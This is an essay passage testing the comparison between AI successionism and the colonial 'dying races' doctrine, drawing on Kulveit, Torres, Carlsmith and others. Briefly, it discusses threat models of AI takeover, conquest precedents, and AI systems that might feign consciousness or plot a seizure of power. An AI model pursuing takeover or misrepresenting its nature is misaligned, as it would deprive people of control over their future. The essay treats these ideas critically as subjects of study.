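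The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis was much clearer in "The Silicon Man", which Teslo quotes. Davis wrote that "man evolved to mine the silicon", which makes replacement the purpose of human evolution. Natural selection has no purposes, so even a complete theory of evolution could not show that humans evolved in order to be replaced.

Many people expect AI to take over but do not welcome it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that a benevolent AI would permanently rule humanity, and that this was "not my preferred outcome", though better than everybody dying. People who warn that AI may cause human extinction share part of the successionists' forecast but do not welcome that outcome, and most think whether it happens depends on what governments and companies do.

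In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people shared this view because they felt the replacement was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus, and adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

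### How common the view is in 2026

Several observers agree that few people welcome human extinction. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told the *Wall Street Journal* that these people were few but held very influential positions. In an extract reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says that such opinions come up regularly when AI researchers talk at dinners and parties. Shapiro calls the group "growing, but still small". Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that all humans could disappear if something better took their place, but doesn't think this view is common.

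Vox, by contrast, says that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Its best evidence is that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American policy came to Faggella's meeting. But their attendance shows interest in the subject more than agreement with Faggella. The meeting was by invitation, some guests wanted humans to merge with AI, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

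Vox also mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These remarks show a liking for speed. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman has since called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea". He also co-signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026.

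Support for handover seems to be wider, but who holds the view is disputed. In November 2026, Mills reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Ball told Mills that this expectation was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and that some people there thought the handover would be good.

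Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. His statements and his rivals' come from companies facing growing public hostility to AI, so they are better evidence of what the companies want the public to hear than of what their staff believe.

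Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the only figure in circulation, which is Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. This is one person's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier. The estimate also counts people who would accept rule by AI, most of whom want humanity to survive.

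## How far the colonial comparison holds for AI

### Who has drawn it

People have compared machines with colonists for as long as they have predicted that machines will succeed humanity. When Samuel Butler sent his letter to the Christchurch newspaper in 1863, colonists were fighting Māori in Taranaki. *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2025) quotes his remark that people were "creating our own successors" and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Butler, himself a settler, was applying to all of humanity a term that settlers used for the peoples they were displacing.

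H. G. Wells reversed the roles more openly in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a novel in which Martians invade England. The narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, because European immigrants had wiped out the Tasmanians in fifty years. He doubts that people with such a record are "such apostles of mercy" as to complain. Wells called the event a war and named the people who waged it, which is the opposite of naturalising it. But he also counted the Tasmanians among the "inferior races" and believed that none were left, although Fanny Cochrane Smith was still alive. In the end, bacteria kill the Martians, who have no resistance to them, whereas disease had helped the European invaders take America.

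Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, examines the beliefs behind conquest, starting with Aristotle's claim that people with more reason are born to rule and those who lack it are slaves by nature. Europeans revived this argument to justify taking colonies. Cave cites the historian Michael Adas, who quotes the Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar's complaint that "primitive peoples" had not "added one iota" to the world's knowledge. According to Adas, this supposed backwardness served to justify even the extermination of the Tasmanians.

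Cave thinks the same history helps to explain the fear of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. People who have long believed that the clever should rule may expect a cleverer machine to rule them. He adds that affluent white men, whose privileges rested on this belief, have the most to lose, and cites an observation from 2016 that they were the most vocal about superintelligence. This may explain where some of the fear came from, but it can't show whether the fear is justified. People can also fear domination without holding this belief, as the Cherokee feared Georgia without thinking that Georgians were born to rule them.

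In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good. A story in which AI replacing humanity is desirable or inevitable relieves the discomfort this causes. Kulveit lists older ideas that this story can use, including contempt for humanity, guilt about the treatment of animals, and claims to know the direction of history. He writes that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know the direction of history, and gives communism, fascism and religious fundamentalism as examples, but not colonialism.

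That by itself is only a weak reason for suspicion. Kulveit's impression is that many large ideologies contain the claim in some form, and some of them did a great deal of good. The American abolitionist Theodore Parker preached that the arc of the moral universe bends towards justice. Distinguishing Parker from Buller requires looking at what each man thought people should do about the outcome he expected.

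Other critics compare successionism to eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate the rest, whereas the people Torres calls digital eugenicists want digital beings to replace the whole species. The essayist Rudolf (2026) calls the successionists' attitude "cosmo-eugenicist" because they tell people to give up their place to something supposedly better.

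Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, asks how a few conquerors took so much of the world so quickly, and whether an AI could do something similar. He writes about the conquest rather than the stories people told to excuse it, and he says the cases don't prove anything about AI.

None of these writers directly compares AI successionism with the dying races doctrine, but they supply parts of the comparison, which can be tested against what successionists have written.

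### Who does the replacing

Andrew Jackson wrote that the eastern tribes had "melted away", as if nobody had driven them out. Moravec, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, similarly wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will replace us. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human? (2024)* quotes a news report about an effective accelerationist website that describes "technocapitalistic progress" as inevitable. But it is companies, not genes or progress, that train AI systems, with investors' money and under governments that could restrict them.

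The omission is harder to excuse than it was in the colonies. Colonists could truthfully say that nobody had intended measles to spread and that nobody then knew how to stop it, whereas companies train large AI systems deliberately. A better defence is that each company expects a rival to go ahead if it stops. That may be true, but the companies are still making decisions that depend on one another, and an enforceable agreement could change them.

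Some successionists acknowledge that people would bring about humanity's replacement. Torres quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that people should "engineer our extinction" once artificial creatures could have better lives with the same resources. Faggella also calls on people to build a successor deliberately. Eugenics is a closer precedent for these two than the dying races doctrine, because eugenicists openly called for governments to act. The doctrine better fits Moravec and Sutton when they describe replacement as inevitable.

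Critics can make the same omission. Kulveit describes cultural evolution as a search process that finds whatever ideas best relieve people's discomfort. He says he largely sets aside individual choices to make the wider pattern visible. Still, someone who reads only his account might conclude that successionism spreads like smallpox, when particular people write the essays and hold the meetings that promote it.

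### A forecast as a reason not to resist

Truthdig quotes Sutton as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" the succession. The Aborigines Protection Society complained about the same fatalism in 1837, but then it discouraged action by people who did not face extinction themselves, whereas Sutton tells everyone under threat, himself included, not to resist.

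One reader who replied to Kulveit's essay defends a milder position. He calls himself a "Unionist", hopes humanity will survive, and would ideally like a pause in AI development. But he thinks "the cat is already out of the bag", since AI is improving far faster than humans could improve themselves. He therefore wants people to accept that they will be less capable than AI and negotiate the best terms they can. If his forecast is right, this is sensible, because effort spent on a hopeless fight can't go into negotiating.

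The colonial record is a reason to check the forecast that AI will replace humanity before accepting it. In 1888 The Age took Aboriginal extinction for granted while reporting more births than deaths on Victoria's stations. People preparing for a defeat they consider certain may stop looking for evidence that they could avoid it.

The forecast could also matter more for AI than it did in the colonies. Settlers wanted land whatever they thought about extinction, so the doctrine was seldom what made them start taking it. Companies also want the profits from AI, but they need skilled people to keep working on it, many of whom have heard the warnings. If these people come to believe that somebody will build a successor anyway, they lose one reason to refuse to help. Kulveit's account of people who don't want to be on the "wrong side of history" fits this, though he doesn't measure how many people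 reason that way.

Many people who expect AI to take over campaign for laws to prevent it, so the expectation doesn't by itself make people passive. Missionary societies similarly used the threat of extinction to lobby the Colonial Office.

### Superior by whose measure

Europeans pointed to their ships, guns and factories as proof that they were superior. Cave explains that colonial powers used technology to conquer other peoples, then treated it as evidence that they had been entitled to conquer them. Te Ara's *The Aryan Māori and other stereotypes* quotes a writer who compared the Māori with the "fresh and full vigour" of the spreading Anglo-Saxons and declared the Māori the loser in the "struggle for existence". He measured vigour by how fast a people was spreading, so the people taking the land were bound to seem more vigorous.

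Some successionists choose their measure in the same way. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the New York Times as reporting that Larry Page predicted many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and "the best would win". His "best" is as ambiguous as Wallace's "higher", since the strongest competitor need not be the most valuable. Verdon's preference for systems that use more energy is similarly biased, because it favours industrial machines over almost anything alive.

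The *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted on Slashdot calls such people "Cheerful Apocalyptics". It finds two value judgments behind their neutral-sounding forecasts, a distaste for the human body and a version of the maxim that "might makes right". This is fair to Page as the newspapers report him, but much less fair to Faggella, who asks whether an AI would be conscious and have good experiences. A weak or peaceful being could do well on that test.

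Even intelligence is a narrower measure than it sounds. Cave criticises a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, which said that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence. He cites the psychologist Ian Deary's list of valuable things that intelligence tests don't measure, including wisdom, altruism and leadership. He adds that for much of the past two thousand years people would have thought this claim about civilisation plainly false, because they ranked piety or hard work higher. The scientists could reply that they meant something broader than a test score, but then an AI's success in mathematics or programming would be little evidence that it had the other qualities.

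The Vox reporter objected to the idea of a cosmic scale, writing that value is "always value to someone". Many philosophers would disagree, since suffering seems bad whether or not anybody else minds it. The colonial record doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the people doing the measuring usually chose a scale on which they did well. Successionists who admire intelligence are in a similar position, since they often make their living from it.

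Shiller's argument that resources should go to whoever could get more good out of them resembles the settlers' complaint in British Columbia that Indians were not using their land. He is more consistent than the settlers, because he would give up his own species' share, while they wanted somebody else's. But a people's claim to its home has never depended only on how efficiently it uses the land, and his rule would leave nobody secure in what they have, since a being that could use it better might always come along.

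### Who counts as a descendant

Jackson compared the disappearance of tribes to one generation making room for the next. Moravec and Sutton use the same comparison when they call AI systems humanity's children. In both cases, the comparison makes the replacement of one group by another seem like an ordinary family event.

Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which the human species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving successors. Somebody who counts AI systems as part of "humanity" can therefore campaign against human extinction without objecting to the death of every human being. Torres calls this a linguistic trick. Some people may use the wider definition sincerely, but people who hear "humanity will survive" are likely to think that it includes them.

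The doctrine's supporters counted only people of full descent as members of a people, which excluded its other living descendants. Successionists, by contrast, define humanity widely enough to include machines. Both definitions make a loss look different from how the people concerned would see it.

AI systems learn from human writing, so there is some basis for calling them descendants. But Fanny Cochrane Smith's children were Aboriginal because their family and community regarded them as such, not because an outsider found the idea attractive. Kulveit argues that most humans want their own children to inherit the future, so a successor that most humans reject would have to take over by force or trickery. He cites no survey of what most humans want, though a contrary result would be surprising.

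### Kindness in place of a choice

Featherston offered the Māori a comfortable death, and Jackson said the government "kindly offers" the Indians a new home. Moravec offers humanity a long retirement on a pension funded by taxes on robots. His offer is far better, since people would be rich and could go on living. But it has the same weakness as the colonial offers, because the recipients would depend on the goodwill of others.

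The people living on Manitoulin had a treaty with Sir Francis Bond Head, but they could not enforce it when the government wanted the land back. The pension Moravec describes would likewise be safe only while human governments could still tax the robot companies, and people would need it most when governments were losing that power.

Supporters of handover can answer that they would give power only to an AI whose good aims they had already confirmed, and that such an AI might keep its promises better than the governors of Upper Canada did. That may be true, but someone would have to decide that the AI's aims were good, and most people would have to rely on that judgment.

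Faggella's definition of a worthy successor seems to include consent. Torres quotes him as describing an intelligence so valuable that "you would gladly prefer" it to govern instead of humanity. But he doesn't say who "you" is. The audience at his meetings might gladly hand over control even if most of the world would not. Kulveit complains that successionists often avoid this question, and asks whether they think the replacement should go ahead if living humans refuse.

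Colonised peoples faced the same problem. Congress debated what would be good for the Cherokee without giving them a vote.

### Where the cases differ

Unlike Buller, successionists belong to the group that would disappear, so they aren't disposing of other people's future in quite the way he did. This makes them look more sincere, and it removes the colonists' most obvious motive, which was to get the land. But successionists can still have a personal stake in AI. A founder can make a fortune from it long before it replaces anyone, and some guests at Faggella's New York meeting hoped to be among the few who would merge with the machines.

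The Cherokee editor Elias Boudinot may be a closer parallel than Buller. He was sincere and shared his people's danger when he helped sign away their eastern land, but that did not give him the right to decide for the rest of them. But Boudinot was trying to save his people, while the most radical successionists would accept that nobody survives.

A second difference favours the successionists. The colonists' advantages did not show that they had better minds, but an AI could be better than any human at planning, persuasion, science and war. If so, the failed predictions about the Māori offer little comfort. Māori numbers recovered partly because survivors and their children acquired immunity, and because people like Ngata and Buck mastered the colonists' law and medicine. Humans cannot become immune to a cleverer opponent, and they might be unable to learn what a superintelligence knows.

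A commenter on one of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essays was more hopeful. He pointed out that clever people don't band together against everyone else, and suggested that AI systems wouldn't unite against humans either. They might have different goals, and any AI that planned a takeover would risk being exposed by another. That could make a sudden seizure of power less likely. The colonial record is less encouraging about slow losses, since British Columbia and the federal government quarrelled for decades over Indian reserves and the bands still lost land.

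Another difference is that people would have to build the AI that replaced them. In the first essay of his series, Carlsmith sums up the case for worrying about AI as the "second species" argument, which holds that powerful AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, stronger than humans, and that this is frightening. He accepts that this is far from a proof, partly because "we get to build the aliens in question". No Māori council had any say in what the British wanted or how many of them came, but the makers of AI can test it, train it differently, or decline to make it. People therefore have more control than colonised peoples had, and the makers of AI have more responsibility than anybody had for the first epidemics.

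The makers of AI have more of that control than everyone else, though. The governor of American Samoa could keep influenza out whatever other governments did, but a country that bans dangerous AI at home could still be harmed by a system built elsewhere.

Finally, no colonial case involved the whole of humanity. The Cherokee could appeal to Congress and William Cooper could appeal to the king, and even if neither listened, other people might. Colonised peoples also had survivors who could dispute the story afterwards. Te Rangi Hīroa, for example, was able to refute Archdeacon Walsh after two more censuses. If a forecast of humanity's end came true, no one would be left to ask who had been responsible. People might discover that such a forecast was false only by continuing to resist it.

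### Objections to making the comparison

An idea with a bad history can still be true, as the theory of natural selection is despite its use by racists. Cave similarly says that the past use of intelligence to excuse domination does not discredit the whole science of measuring it. So a critic can't dismiss successionism by pointing out that it sounds like Newman. If "it will happen, so it is good" is a bad argument, the reason is not that colonists used it.

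Buller, Featherston and Walsh all confidently told the public that the Māori would die out, and all three were wrong. Featherston was also helping to buy Māori land. Their record is still some evidence about how well people forecast the end of others when they stand to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about Sutton, who is forecasting something different and would share the consequences.

The second objection concerns motives. In a long reply to Kulveit, one reader, whom another identifies as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, says it is "bad form to psychologize" opponents before answering their arguments. He adds that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI, and that Kulveit has given one camp a new weapon against the other. Another reader doubts the diagnosis, suggesting that most successionists feel no fear or sadness that needs relieving, because they assume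 progress is good.

Kulveit had put some counter-arguments in an appendix. He replied that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of doom, and that readers get confused if he explains the theory without an example. But he accepted that he should have used several examples. The objection is largely right, and it also applies to the colonial comparison. Even if a company calls AI inevitable because it sells AI, AI may still be inevitable. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, as Kelly Miller did when he answered Hoffman's forecast for Black Americans by showing what was causing the deaths.

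Comparisons can also put very different people in one category. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan makes this complaint about earlier work by Torres, which used the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs common in Silicon Valley. Brennan agrees that people there share many assumptions, just as American Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anybody who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all.

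The eugenics essay has the same fault. It groups Faggella with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by Brennan's account wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would trade humanity for caring superintelligences, but only if there were no other reliable way to get them. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* extends the charge to a book that warns against superintelligence. It quotes a report saying that humanity should build such systems one day, once it knows how to do so safely. These people do have similar long-run hopes, but a label that covers both those who want to hurry and those who want to stop is of little use in deciding what to do now.

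Another objection is that the comparison uses the suffering of colonised peoples for somebody else's cause. Successionists have not killed anyone or taken anyone's land, and comparing them to Trotha would trivialise what he did. The comparison could also mislead readers about peoples who still exist. Wells used the Tasmanians to make English readers imagine their own defeat, and in doing so told a large audience that a living people no longer existed. Many Americans already think of Native Americans as people of the past, and writers who mention them only as a warning about AI could strengthen that impression.

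Comparison isn't disrespectful in itself. William Apess compared the plagues that killed Indians with those that struck London, and Cooper compared his own people with the Inuit. A writer on AI can avoid Wells's mistake by getting the history right, saying that these peoples are still here, and crediting them with the arguments they made first. The Cherokee Phoenix criticised appeals to inevitable extinction in 1829, long before anyone applied them to machines.

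The most difficult objection is that if AI systems become conscious, people who insist on human control might be the ones in the colonists' position, ruling over minds they consider unfit to rule themselves. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related charge, quoted in Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong words for the attitude of people who fear AI. Hanson argues that AI systems will resemble humans more than people expect, because companies will design them to fit into human jobs and the law will restrain them, and that future humans will differ from us more than people expect. He therefore considers it mostly prejudice to fear AI systems more than our distant descendants.

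Carlsmith takes the charge seriously but rejects much of it. He says that many of the people most worried about AI are quite willing to care about the welfare of digital minds. He argues that tolerance has never required anyone to give power to a person who wants to kill them. He considers some kinds of fear reasonable, though he admits that people have a long history of mistaking the merely different for the dangerous. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that do human jobs will have human values, and that laws protecting people might not hold if the machines had most of the power. But Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling what future beings will value.

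Putting AI systems in the place of colonised peoples also fails because those peoples were defending homes and governments they already had, while humans have taken no country from future AI systems. If some of these systems can suffer, history is a good reason to treat them decently even before it is convenient for their owners.

It may also be hard to learn what AI systems want. The Cherokee and the Māori could speak for themselves, and those in power had little excuse for not listening. Carlsmith expects that companies will train AI systems to seem human, and that some systems may have reasons to appear more conscious than they are. Kulveit notes that companies, by contrast, often instruct their systems to deny being conscious. An AI's testimony is therefore weak evidence either way, and people could make a terrible mistake by believing it or by ignoring it.

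### What a critic may conclude

Critics can fairly reject "inevitable" as an answer to who is responsible, based on the colonial precedent alone. Colonists, officials and scientists used that word about outcomes that depended on land sales, troops and budgets. When Sutton or Mechanize use it about AI, critics can ask which companies and governments would have to act, what they would gain, and what would happen if they stopped. Critics can also insist that people offered generous terms still need the power to refuse them.

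The precedent doesn't justify calling successionists racists or killers, and it gives no reason to think that digital minds could never matter. It also doesn't make the forecast of replacement unlikely, because that depends on what AI systems will be able to do and what people allow, and nineteenth-century records contain no evidence about either.
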